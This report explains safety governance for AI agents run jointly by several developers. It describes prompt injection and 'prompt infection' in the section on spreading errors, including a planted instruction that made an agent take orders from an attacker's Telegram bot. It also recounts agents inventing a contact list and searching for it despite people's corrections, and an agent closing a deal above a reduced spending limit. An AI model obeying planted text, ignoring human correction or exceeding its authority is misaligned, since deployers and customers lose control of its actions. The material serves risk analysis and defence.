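# Interim safety standards for AI systems deployed jointly by several developers

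## What a multi-developer deployment is and which standards are missing

A multi-developer deployment combines AI systems or components from two or more developers in the same process. A developer is the organisation that builds a model or an agent. A deployer is the organisation that uses it and is responsible for what it does in that use. An agent is an AI system that works towards an assigned goal by planning and taking actions through tools in repeated steps. Companies can combine such systems by layering them or running them side by side.

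In a layered deployment, one company's agent runs on another company's model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, describes three components of an agent. The language model does the planning. The harness is software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to it, and the scaffold is further software that gives the model its tools, memory and other services. A company can take the model from one supplier and the rest from another. For example, an insurer that builds a claims agent on Amazon's Bedrock Agents uses Amazon's software and can choose a model by Anthropic or another developer from Amazon's catalogue. If the agent pays a claim it should have refused, the fault may lie in the model, in Amazon's software or in the insurer's instructions,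 and no single company can fix all three.

In a side-by-side deployment, agents from different developers interact. Rocket, a US mortgage lender, and the property site Redfin are building one with Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents for businesses. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, the system will let Meta's Muse agent, acting for a consumer, go from finding a home to securing the loan. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent can affect another as interaction, so two assistants that edit the same calendar qualify even if they never exchange messages. The two forms of deployment can also be combined, since either agent in a side-by-side deployment may run on a third company's model.

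Side-by-side deployment across companies is still new. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026. They mostly found internal assistants whose output someone checks, plus narrow customer-facing agents under strict limits. When one of these narrow systems used several agents, one typically handed the whole case to the next. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. Their findings come from a selection of firms rather than a survey, and the market is changing quickly. Consumers' own agents have already begun to appear as "users" of company services.

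### Standards, frameworks, protocols, contracts and doctrine

The mortgage case helps distinguish several kinds of document that are easy to confuse. A technical protocol specifies how systems connect and format their messages. Meta and Sierra are drafting one, the Personal Agent Protocol. According to The Paypers, an agent starts as a guest on a company's website, and the customer can then sign in and grant it read-only or write access. The sessions use OAuth, a common method for giving software limited access to an account. Following the protocol lets two systems communicate, but it doesn't establish that either is safe to communicate with.

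A contract binds the companies that sign it, and a court can enforce it. It might settle who pays if an agent submits a false loan application, or how quickly one company has to warn the other about a fault. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. The developer can revise it on its own, without asking the lender whose customers rely on the agent.

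A standard sets requirements that many organisations can adopt and that an outsider can check. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) classes standards as "soft law", along with certifications and codes of conduct, and statutes and regulations as "hard law". A company can therefore usually ignore a standard until a law or contract refers to it.

Doctrine is a military term for the written principles and procedures by which a force plans and operates. It covers people and units as much as machines. It is in this list because military coalitions also have to run joint operations without a complete set of common rules, and they often adopt one member's doctrine instead.

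An interim standard is a set of safety requirements that the parties adopt for a limited time, until a common standard replaces them. Its wording could be identical to that of a permanent standard, but it is interim because it takes its force from the parties' own agreement, normally a contract, and that agreement is temporary. Under an expiry clause, the requirements lapse on a set date or after a set event unless the parties renew them.

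### Where an interim standard can apply

How much such an agreement can achieve depends on who already governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

- **Singular governance.** One organisation deploys every agent in the system and can change or stop any of them. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. An insurer's internal claims pipeline is a typical case.
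- **Federated governance.** Several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which they negotiate themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. Each governs its own agents and loses direct reach over the rest. Trust rests on the shared framework.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet unknown counterparties with no central authority. The default is distrust, so an organisation has to contain and verify every interaction. A minimum level of governance can still emerge if participants voluntarily adopt shared standards.

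Each tier adds new risks to those of the tier before it. An organisation in a federated arrangement still has all the problems of running its own agents, and it also has to work with partners whose incentives differ from its own and whose systems it cannot inspect.

An interim standard fits naturally in the federated tier because that tier depends on agreed rules. Where no official body has published suitable rules, the parties have to write or borrow them.

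Singular governance can also involve several developers, because the tiers depend on who deploys the agents. A bank that buys agents from several developers and runs them all itself falls under singular governance. It can set permissions and switch agents off without consulting anyone, but it usually cannot inspect or retrain a supplier's model. Reid and colleagues note that buying agents as a service raises new questions about supplier risk. The bank could use an interim standard as a set of purchase conditions. A layered deployment with only one agent raises the same supplier questions but falls outside the framework, because Reid and colleagues analyse only failures that arise between agents.

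In open environments, an interim standard binds only the organisations that accept it, so it cannot bind an anonymous agent from the web. A company can make acceptance a condition of entry, which would in effect move the interaction into the federated tier. The Personal Agent Protocol might have some of this effect for consumer agents because it lets businesses limit what visiting agents do, but the partners have not yet published even version 0.1 of the specification.

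### Formal standards in December 2026

Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and report that firms are unsure which ones to follow. But no common safety standard yet covers a process in which several developers' systems act together. Such a standard would set out how the parties identify each other's agents, who may authorise what, which records they keep, when a person has to step in, and how to test the systems together.

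The main US effort is a programme for AI agents, launched in February 2026 by what was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open agent protocols, and research into agent identity and security evaluation. The first consultations closed in March and April.

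The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". In recent US documents, "SI agent" means an AI agent and does not imply superhuman ability.

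Work on agent identity has probably come furthest. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets. It followed a concept paper earlier in the year that drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, involve people when the stakes rise, and record actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

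These tenets would suit a deployment between companies well. A lender, for example, could use them to check whether an agent acts for a particular customer, and with what authority. But they are design goals in a blog post. Biometric Update reports that NIST accepts that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and that the project's final product, a practice guide, is still to come. Two companies could adopt the tenets now as contract terms that lapse when the guide appears, which would make them an interim standard.

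Work on incidents is at a similar stage. In October 2026, the standards agency NIST wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It offers ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents do not act as intended or authorised. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it states that the practices may also apply to deployers. It defines a control incident in terms of limits that "the operator" has imposed. That definition fits a laboratory running its own test better than a process with several operators, where one company may permit an action that breaks another's rule.

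For incidents in ordinary use, NIST has so far published mostly plans. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, following a May workshop with more than 400 participants, the agency intends to update its core incident-response guidance and develop guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Companies drafting an interim agreement can settle such terms between themselves without waiting for a standard.

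Evaluation guidance is also in draft. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a document about measuring uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Measuring uplift doesn't test whether two developers' agents behave safely together.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its supporting standards are late. The Act imposes extensive documentation and monitoring duties on high-risk systems. Companies were supposed to meet many of these duties by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline, and the EU then postponed the duties. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law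 Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety rules. For at least another year, therefore, companies that jointly deploy a high-risk system will have neither the duties nor a finished set of harmonised standards to settle their arrangements with one another. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and a planned industry standards body may fill some of the gap.

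### What the agent protocols do and what they leave out

Technical protocols have developed much faster than safety standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers actions the agent can call, data it can read and ready-made prompts, and the agent's software requests them in a common format. A lender that makes its rate tables available through an MCP server doesn't have to write a separate connection for every developer's agent.

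Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed and contributed to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its skills and address. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and exchanges messages about it.

MCP and A2A deliver what Faveri and colleagues call technical interoperability: the systems connect. Regulatory interoperability, in which the rules on both sides overlap and agree, is a separate achievement. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, tried to measure how far the protocols go towards governance. They drew six dimensions from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards:

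- membership: admitting and removing participants and giving them roles;
- deliberation: structured argument, with challenges and responses;
- voting: combining the participants' positions into a decision;
- dissent preservation: keeping minority views in the record;
- human escalation: conditions for sending a decision to a person with authority;
- audit and replay: a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision.

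They then read the specifications of five protocols as of June 2026 and scored each one on every dimension as supported (two points), partial (one) or absent (none). They counted only what the specification defines. No protocol fully supported any dimension.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Partial support | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Finding agents and delegating tasks | Membership | 1 |
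| ACP (IBM Research) | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 (Ethereum draft) | Identity and reputation records on a blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

Voting, dissent preservation and human escalation were absent from all five. An A2A agent joins by publishing its card, and the protocol defines no way to admit or expel it. ACP lets agents make, accept, reject and counter proposals, which Kang and Diponegoro treat as partial deliberation because it is bargaining between two sides. ANP's identifiers establish who an agent is but do not record which group it belongs to. MCP lets a server request input from the user during a task, but it defines no level of risk or doubt at which a decision must go to someone responsible. ERC-8004 received its mark for auditing because it runs on a blockchain, whose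 history is hard to alter.

Companies may still be able to do something even where the mark is absent. Kang and Diponegoro give the example of five agents that must decide together whether a system design meets compliance rules. A2A could carry a message in which one agent casts a vote or calls for a human decision. But it would treat the message as opaque content and could not check that the voter was entitled to vote or that the human received the case. The companies would have to build those checks themselves and make them compatible.

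The paper's stated limitations are that protocols change quickly, that a "partial" score involves judgement, that its dimensions come from Western organisational theory, and that governance can work without support in the protocol. Some of the scores look debatable. A2A scores nothing for audit, although it has an optional extension that attaches tracking identifiers to tasks, while MCP earns a point for session state and structured responses. The paper also labels the MCP version "v1.1" and gives two different dates for it, so it is not quite clear which text the scores refer to.

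That text is now out of date. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes a specification dated 28 July 2026, which makes the protocol stateless, replaces the session handshake with direct discovery and adds a framework for extensions. MCP's single point for audit rested partly on session state, so MCP might lose that point if it were scored again. But the extensions framework gives developers a regular place to add governance features. Kang and Diponegoro had found such a place only in A2A, and nobody had yet proposed a governance extension for it, though they thought the gap could narrow considerably within six to twelve months.

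A more basic doubt is whether the six dimensions fit the problem. Kang and Diponegoro have in mind communities of agents that make decisions together, and few companies run anything like that. When a consumer's agent asks a lender's agent for a quote, the agents don't need to vote, and if the companies disagree about a rule, their staff can settle it. Membership, human escalation and audit do matter here, because a lender needs a way to shut out a partner's faulty agent, a threshold above which a loan decision goes to a person, and a record that both sides will accept after something goes wrong.

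Platforms already supply some of this. Amazon's AgentCore, which Kang and Diponegoro also examined, includes a registry of agents, authorisation rules and an audit log. These controls cover the agents on Amazon's platform, but a partner whose agents run elsewhere would have to agree to matching ones.

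## Mapping who controls what and what can fail between systems

Before companies can agree on requirements, they need to know which company controls each part of the deployment. No company starts with a complete map, because each knows its own systems and sees the others only from outside. The companies can draw the map together in three steps.

1. **List the parts.** Each company writes down every model, agent and tool it contributes, and the operator (the team or firm that runs it from day to day).
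2. **Draw the handoffs.** A handoff is any point where one party's system affects another's.
3. **Record control.** For each handoff, the companies note who can see the action, who can change the system behind it, who can stop the action while it runs, and who can reverse it afterwards.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) provides a usable checklist for the inventory by dividing an agent into its model, memory, design patterns (how the software takes the model through planning and checking), tools and guardrails. Memory should have its own entry because a false record there can affect tasks weeks later. The model's entry should give its developer and version, since two partners may have bought the same model without knowing it. The paper also treats safety as a duty shared by the model provider and the agent's builder, so the inventory should name at least two responsible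 parties for any agent that uses a bought-in model.

The second step can easily miss handoffs other than messages between agents, such as a shared file or usage quota. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may misclassify a service they built for human customers, because the customer may now send an agent. They also describe agents that can open new channels while running. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, a planted instruction made an agent set up a new chat connection and then take messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. A map drawn beforehand would not have shown that connection, so the map should mark every agent that can create new ones.

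As an example of the third step, suppose a home buyer's AI assistant applies for a loan. The lender runs its own agent on another company's model, and that agent can request reports from a credit bureau.

| Handoff | See | Change | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends the application | Both companies see the message; only the assistant's company sees how the assistant produced it | Each company, on its own side | Either, until the lender's agent acts | The lender can delete its copy, but the assistant's company cannot recall the data |
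| Lender's agent calls the model | Lender sees inputs and outputs; only the supplier can inspect the model | Lender changes instructions; supplier changes the model | Lender or supplier | Only the supplier can restore an earlier version |
| Lender's agent requests a credit report | Lender and bureau each see their own log | Lender changes when its agent asks; bureau changes the tool | Either, before the request runs | Only the bureau can remove the request from the buyer's file |
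| Assistant accepts the loan offer | Both see the terms; neither sees how the other's agent interpreted them | Each company, on its own side | Either, before acceptance | Lender and buyer together, or a court |

The last column is usually the hardest to fill in. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment or transferred data to another company, its own company can't undo that alone. It has to rely on the other company's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which are much slower than the agents.

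### Four governance practices at a company boundary

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that multi-agent systems make especially difficult: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. A company can do all four well internally, but they can still fail at a handoff between systems, so the map should show whether each practice still works there.

**Attribution** means establishing which agent caused an outcome and who answers for that agent. Each company's log normally covers only its own systems, and investigators can't join two logs unless the companies use common identifiers. Even a complete record doesn't always show which agent was responsible. The decisive step may be hard to identify in a long chain, or there may be no such step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues conclude that in the last case, only the whole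 set of participating agents can be held responsible. The companies would therefore have to decide in advance how to share the cost.

**Authorisation** means ensuring that every agent acts on a mandate from its principal, the person or organisation it works for. A familiar failure is the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission to do something asks another agent that has it, and the second agent complies. Language models are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. Authority can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Within a single firm, a manager could probably cancel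 the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

**Oversight** means the people responsible can follow what the agents do and intervene. High volume already makes this difficult inside one company. Across companies, each may watch its own agents closely and still miss what the agents do collectively. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch to an insurer after a small price cut, the insurer raises its price in response, and they all switch again. Someone reviewing a single customer's log would see a sensible purchase but miss the swings across the market.

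**Evaluation** means establishing whether the system is fit for its purpose, both before launch and during use. Testing each agent separately is not enough to establish this. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute study by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." The study covers agents within one organisation, which can assemble the whole system in a test environment. A company with outside partners can only simulate the partners' agents from guesswork, unless they all take part in a joint evaluation.

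### When two systems read the same message differently

The most ordinary failure at a handoff is a misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate sentence that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A structured form would have shown two empty fields and prompted a question.

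A form is not enough when the agents belong to different companies, because the field names can match while their meanings differ. Reid and colleagues mention "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. In the loan example, "income" might mean pay before tax to one agent and after tax to the other, and "approved" might mean a provisional answer or a binding offer. Both agents would handle the field correctly by their own company's definition, so neither would raise an error.

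The best-known evidence on such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Reid and colleagues cite its finding that roughly one in three failures was miscoordination between agents. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version covered five open-source frameworks and 150 tasks, and human experts marked the failures. The researchers later extended it to 1,642 traces, or step-by-step records of runs, from seven frameworks, which included AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The study sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Misalignment covers agents that withhold information, fail to ask for clarification, drift from the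 task, or act against their own stated reasoning.

The one-in-three figure is a share of failures, not of all tasks. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that the failure rate varied and reached 86.7% at worst. It also counts only 200 manually annotated traces. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the full set. Such labels are not very stable. When *MAESTRO* (2026) had several models judge the same failed runs, they disagreed about the detailed causes. Also, one team normally configures all the agents in frameworks of this kind. The share could be higher between companies that never designed their agents to work together, but the study doesn't measure that.

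Cemri and colleagues thought that better models would not be enough to fix the problem, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable. *ToMAS* (2026) cites further work in which simpler systems generally beat multi-agent ones at equal cost and computing power. Models have improved since the traces were collected, and the proportions may have shifted. Either way, a company that can remove a handoff from the map should consider doing so.

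Many of these failures are also hard to notice. In *MAESTRO*'s tests, 75.17% of failures were silent, meaning the system finished normally and returned a plausible but unusable answer. A right to stop a partner's agent is of little use if no one notices the failure.

### Errors and instructions that spread

A wrong output becomes more serious when another agent takes it as fact. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a three-agent pipeline, in which the first agent planned, the second carried out the plan and the third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

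An error can spread between systems through a shared file, without any message. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. Another developer's agent, Claude Sonnet, then created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. In the map's terms, the shared folder was a handoff, and nobody had recorded who could write to it or what evidence they needed.

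Malicious instructions can take the same routes. An attacker hides a command in text that an agent will read and includes an instruction to pass it on. Lee and Tiwari (2024), cited by Reid and colleagues, call this prompt infection. Reid and colleagues also report a count of 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The figure includes 60 duplicate posts from one account and counts attempts rather than infections. A company can filter what its own agents read and limit what they may do, but it can't clean a partner's agent or trace an infection through the partner's logs.

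### Shared resources and the GovSim simulations

Agents can also harm one another without exchanging false information. Reid and colleagues imagine several agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each agent makes calls whenever they help its own task, so the allowance runs out early and all the agents stall, including those that made very few calls.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested this kind of problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, fish at the same time, and then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the lake collapses. A run succeeds if the lake lasts 12 months.

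The largest sustainable catch from a stock of *h* is half the stock, the largest *x* for which 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes two tons more, the total catch is 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. After the next month's catch, only 20 tons remain, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but the lake has only 40, so they empty it.

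Piatti and colleagues ran the fishing scenario and two mathematically equivalent ones, about grazing and river pollution, five times each per model. They tested fifteen models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going in eight of 15 runs (53.3%). The rate was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. The other models in the main results never kept the resource going for the full year. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. Companies are in a similar position when they take on a new partner that had no part in working out their existing habits.

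All these models are now old, and later results are mixed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted the full year, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3, while groups of GPT-4o-mini agents destroyed the stock in the first month. The study then mixed models from different developers. Groups of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three survived. With two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish stock collapsed in the first month. The weaker agents fished less after the others had talked to them, but the agents made their first catch before their first conversation.

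Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents did much better, surviving all 12 months, after one added sentence gave the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Companies can put a common limit into every agent's instructions with little effort before their agents first interact.

Written rules helped little in one experiment when resources were too scarce. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents fish from a lake, propose rules as computer code, vote on them and live under the results. The eight models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two Qwen 3.5 models, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted without any agent starving rose from 52.5% without rules to 75.0% with them, but the difference was not statistically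 significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.211). When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share was 0% without rules and 2.5% with them. A starting reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%. Rehm's agents had to meet a minimum catch, so these percentages are not comparable with those of Piatti and colleagues.

The fishing simulations are useful for deciding what to record, even though a loan system differs greatly from a fishing game and a real service can often enforce a quota automatically. For every shared resource, the map should show who measures use, who can limit it, and whether the supply covers what all the parties expect to need. If the supply falls short, a rule against overuse won't be enough, and the companies will have to decide who gets less.

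### Adding up the failures, and why a common model changes the sum

Small failure rates accumulate along a chain. Suppose a loan application passes through three handoffs and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that trouble at one handoff makes trouble at the others neither more nor less likely, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970, or 97.0%.

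Three companies can each meet a 99% success target while the customer gets a service that misses it. If three handoffs each succeed 99% of the time and fail independently, all three succeed for about 97% of applications, which means about 12 failures a day at 400 applications a day. A chain of ten such handoffs would succeed 90.4% of the time and fail about 38 times a day. To keep three handoffs at 99% overall, each would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

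The assumption that handoffs fail independently is weaker when the agents share a base model. They have the same training and many of the same blind spots, so if one mishandles an application, the next is more likely to mishandle it too. In a simple chain, this can reduce the daily number of affected applications, from 12 to four if all three handoffs failed on exactly the same ones. But those four might always involve the same kind of applicant. And if the supplier changed the model for the worse, all three handoffs could deteriorate on the same day, a risk that the average of 12 does not show.

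The greater damage from shared failures is to checking. Suppose two agents assess each of 400 applications a day, each gets 5% of them wrong, and a person reviews only the cases where they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of applications, or one a day. If they always fail on the same applications, both are wrong on 20 a day, and the person won't review any on which they give the same wrong answer.

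Using different models helps, though perhaps less than a buyer would expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Partners may not know how similar their systems are, because a company can't see which model a partner uses unless the partner discloses it.

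Similar agents can also interfere with each other. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model pick up eight balls without communicating, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With randomness in the model's output switched off, the pair never finished, because they kept choosing the same ball and correcting themselves in the same way. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't determine which balls each should take. It did help to prompt each agent to work out how to divide the task and take the part that matched its role. For companies, the simplest equivalent is to write on the map which party's agent handles each shared task.

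### The hazards that no single party can control

With the map complete, the companies can go through the handoffs and ask of each possible failure whether one party could notice it, prevent it, stop it and repair the damage. If so, that party can deal with it under its own rules. The remaining hazards need an agreement. For the loan example, the list might look like this:

| Hazard | What one party can do alone | What it needs from the others |
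|---|---|---|
| "Income" or "approved" has two meanings | The lender can define the terms on its own form | The assistant's company has to use the same definitions |
| The buyer withdraws permission after applying | The assistant's company can stop its assistant | The lender has to receive the withdrawal and halt its agent |
| A false figure or planted instruction spreads | Each company can filter its agents' inputs | The company where it started has to trace it and warn the rest |
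| Agents use up the credit bureau's capacity | The lender can limit its own requests | The bureau has to measure total use and enforce a limit |
| A model update causes errors in several agents | The lender can test the new version after it arrives | The supplier has to give notice, and partners have to disclose which models they use |

The credit bureau and the model supplier may never sign an agreement between the lender and the assistant's company. The two companies can try to get commitments on hazards that depend on the bureau or the supplier through their own supply contracts. If they can't get them, they have to limit how much their agents rely on those services or knowingly accept the risk.

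## Using developers' own safety frameworks as a stopgap

When a supplier won't sign an agreement, its customers can still read what it has published about its own models. Many of the largest developers have a safety framework that partners can borrow from straight away. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, released the latest edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. The report compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

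At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A company that built its agent on one of their models would have had no framework from that supplier to use.

### How a framework works

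Developers start from a very large harm and work back to the abilities a model would need to contribute to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area it sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, while one at the Critical threshold would create a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

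Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, paired with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company can also order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. It treats the result of even a thorough test as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to use it.

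A model that reaches a threshold needs two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with it, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or opening some functions only to vetted customers. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief with a copy could run the model without the developer's monitoring or access limits. At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires deployment safeguards before release and security controls during development. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

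Someone then has to judge whether the protection is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. A board committee oversees them. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting in only eight.

### The current texts of three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

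| | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four, including separate ones for known and novel weapons | High and Critical in each domain | Five critical levels, plus two lower "tracked" levels |
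| Required safeguards | Keep or improve existing protections against weapons misuse; publish regular risk reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A risk assessment before release, with a safety case at critical levels; a recommended security level for each critical level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust as well | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | "The appropriate governance function" |
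| Changes to the text | Board approves, after consulting the trust; Anthropic publishes by the effective date | Advisory group can recommend updates; OpenAI keeps a change log | Review at least once a year; corporate governance bodies review the new version |
| If a rival ships without equivalent safeguards | No general commitment to hold back alone | May lower its own requirements, under conditions | May count the rival's weaker safeguards when it judges what risk is acceptable |

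A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors. The trust and the board must approve a risk report when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Google DeepMind names no equivalent person or body in its framework, so a partner with a question would first have to find out whom to ask.

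The last row matters most to partners who expect a framework to hold under pressure. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind reasons that another release adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. It may also adjust its recommended security for model weights on similar grounds. A fourth company's release of a poorly safeguarded model could therefore loosen the requirements on two of the partners' suppliers at once.

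Anthropic makes commitments for three situations. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with models at that level have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards or delay. If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay. None of these commitments covers a competitor that releases a model with weak safeguards.

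### Why "Critical" has no equivalent elsewhere

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an expert-led test in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In another such test, Astra combined flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

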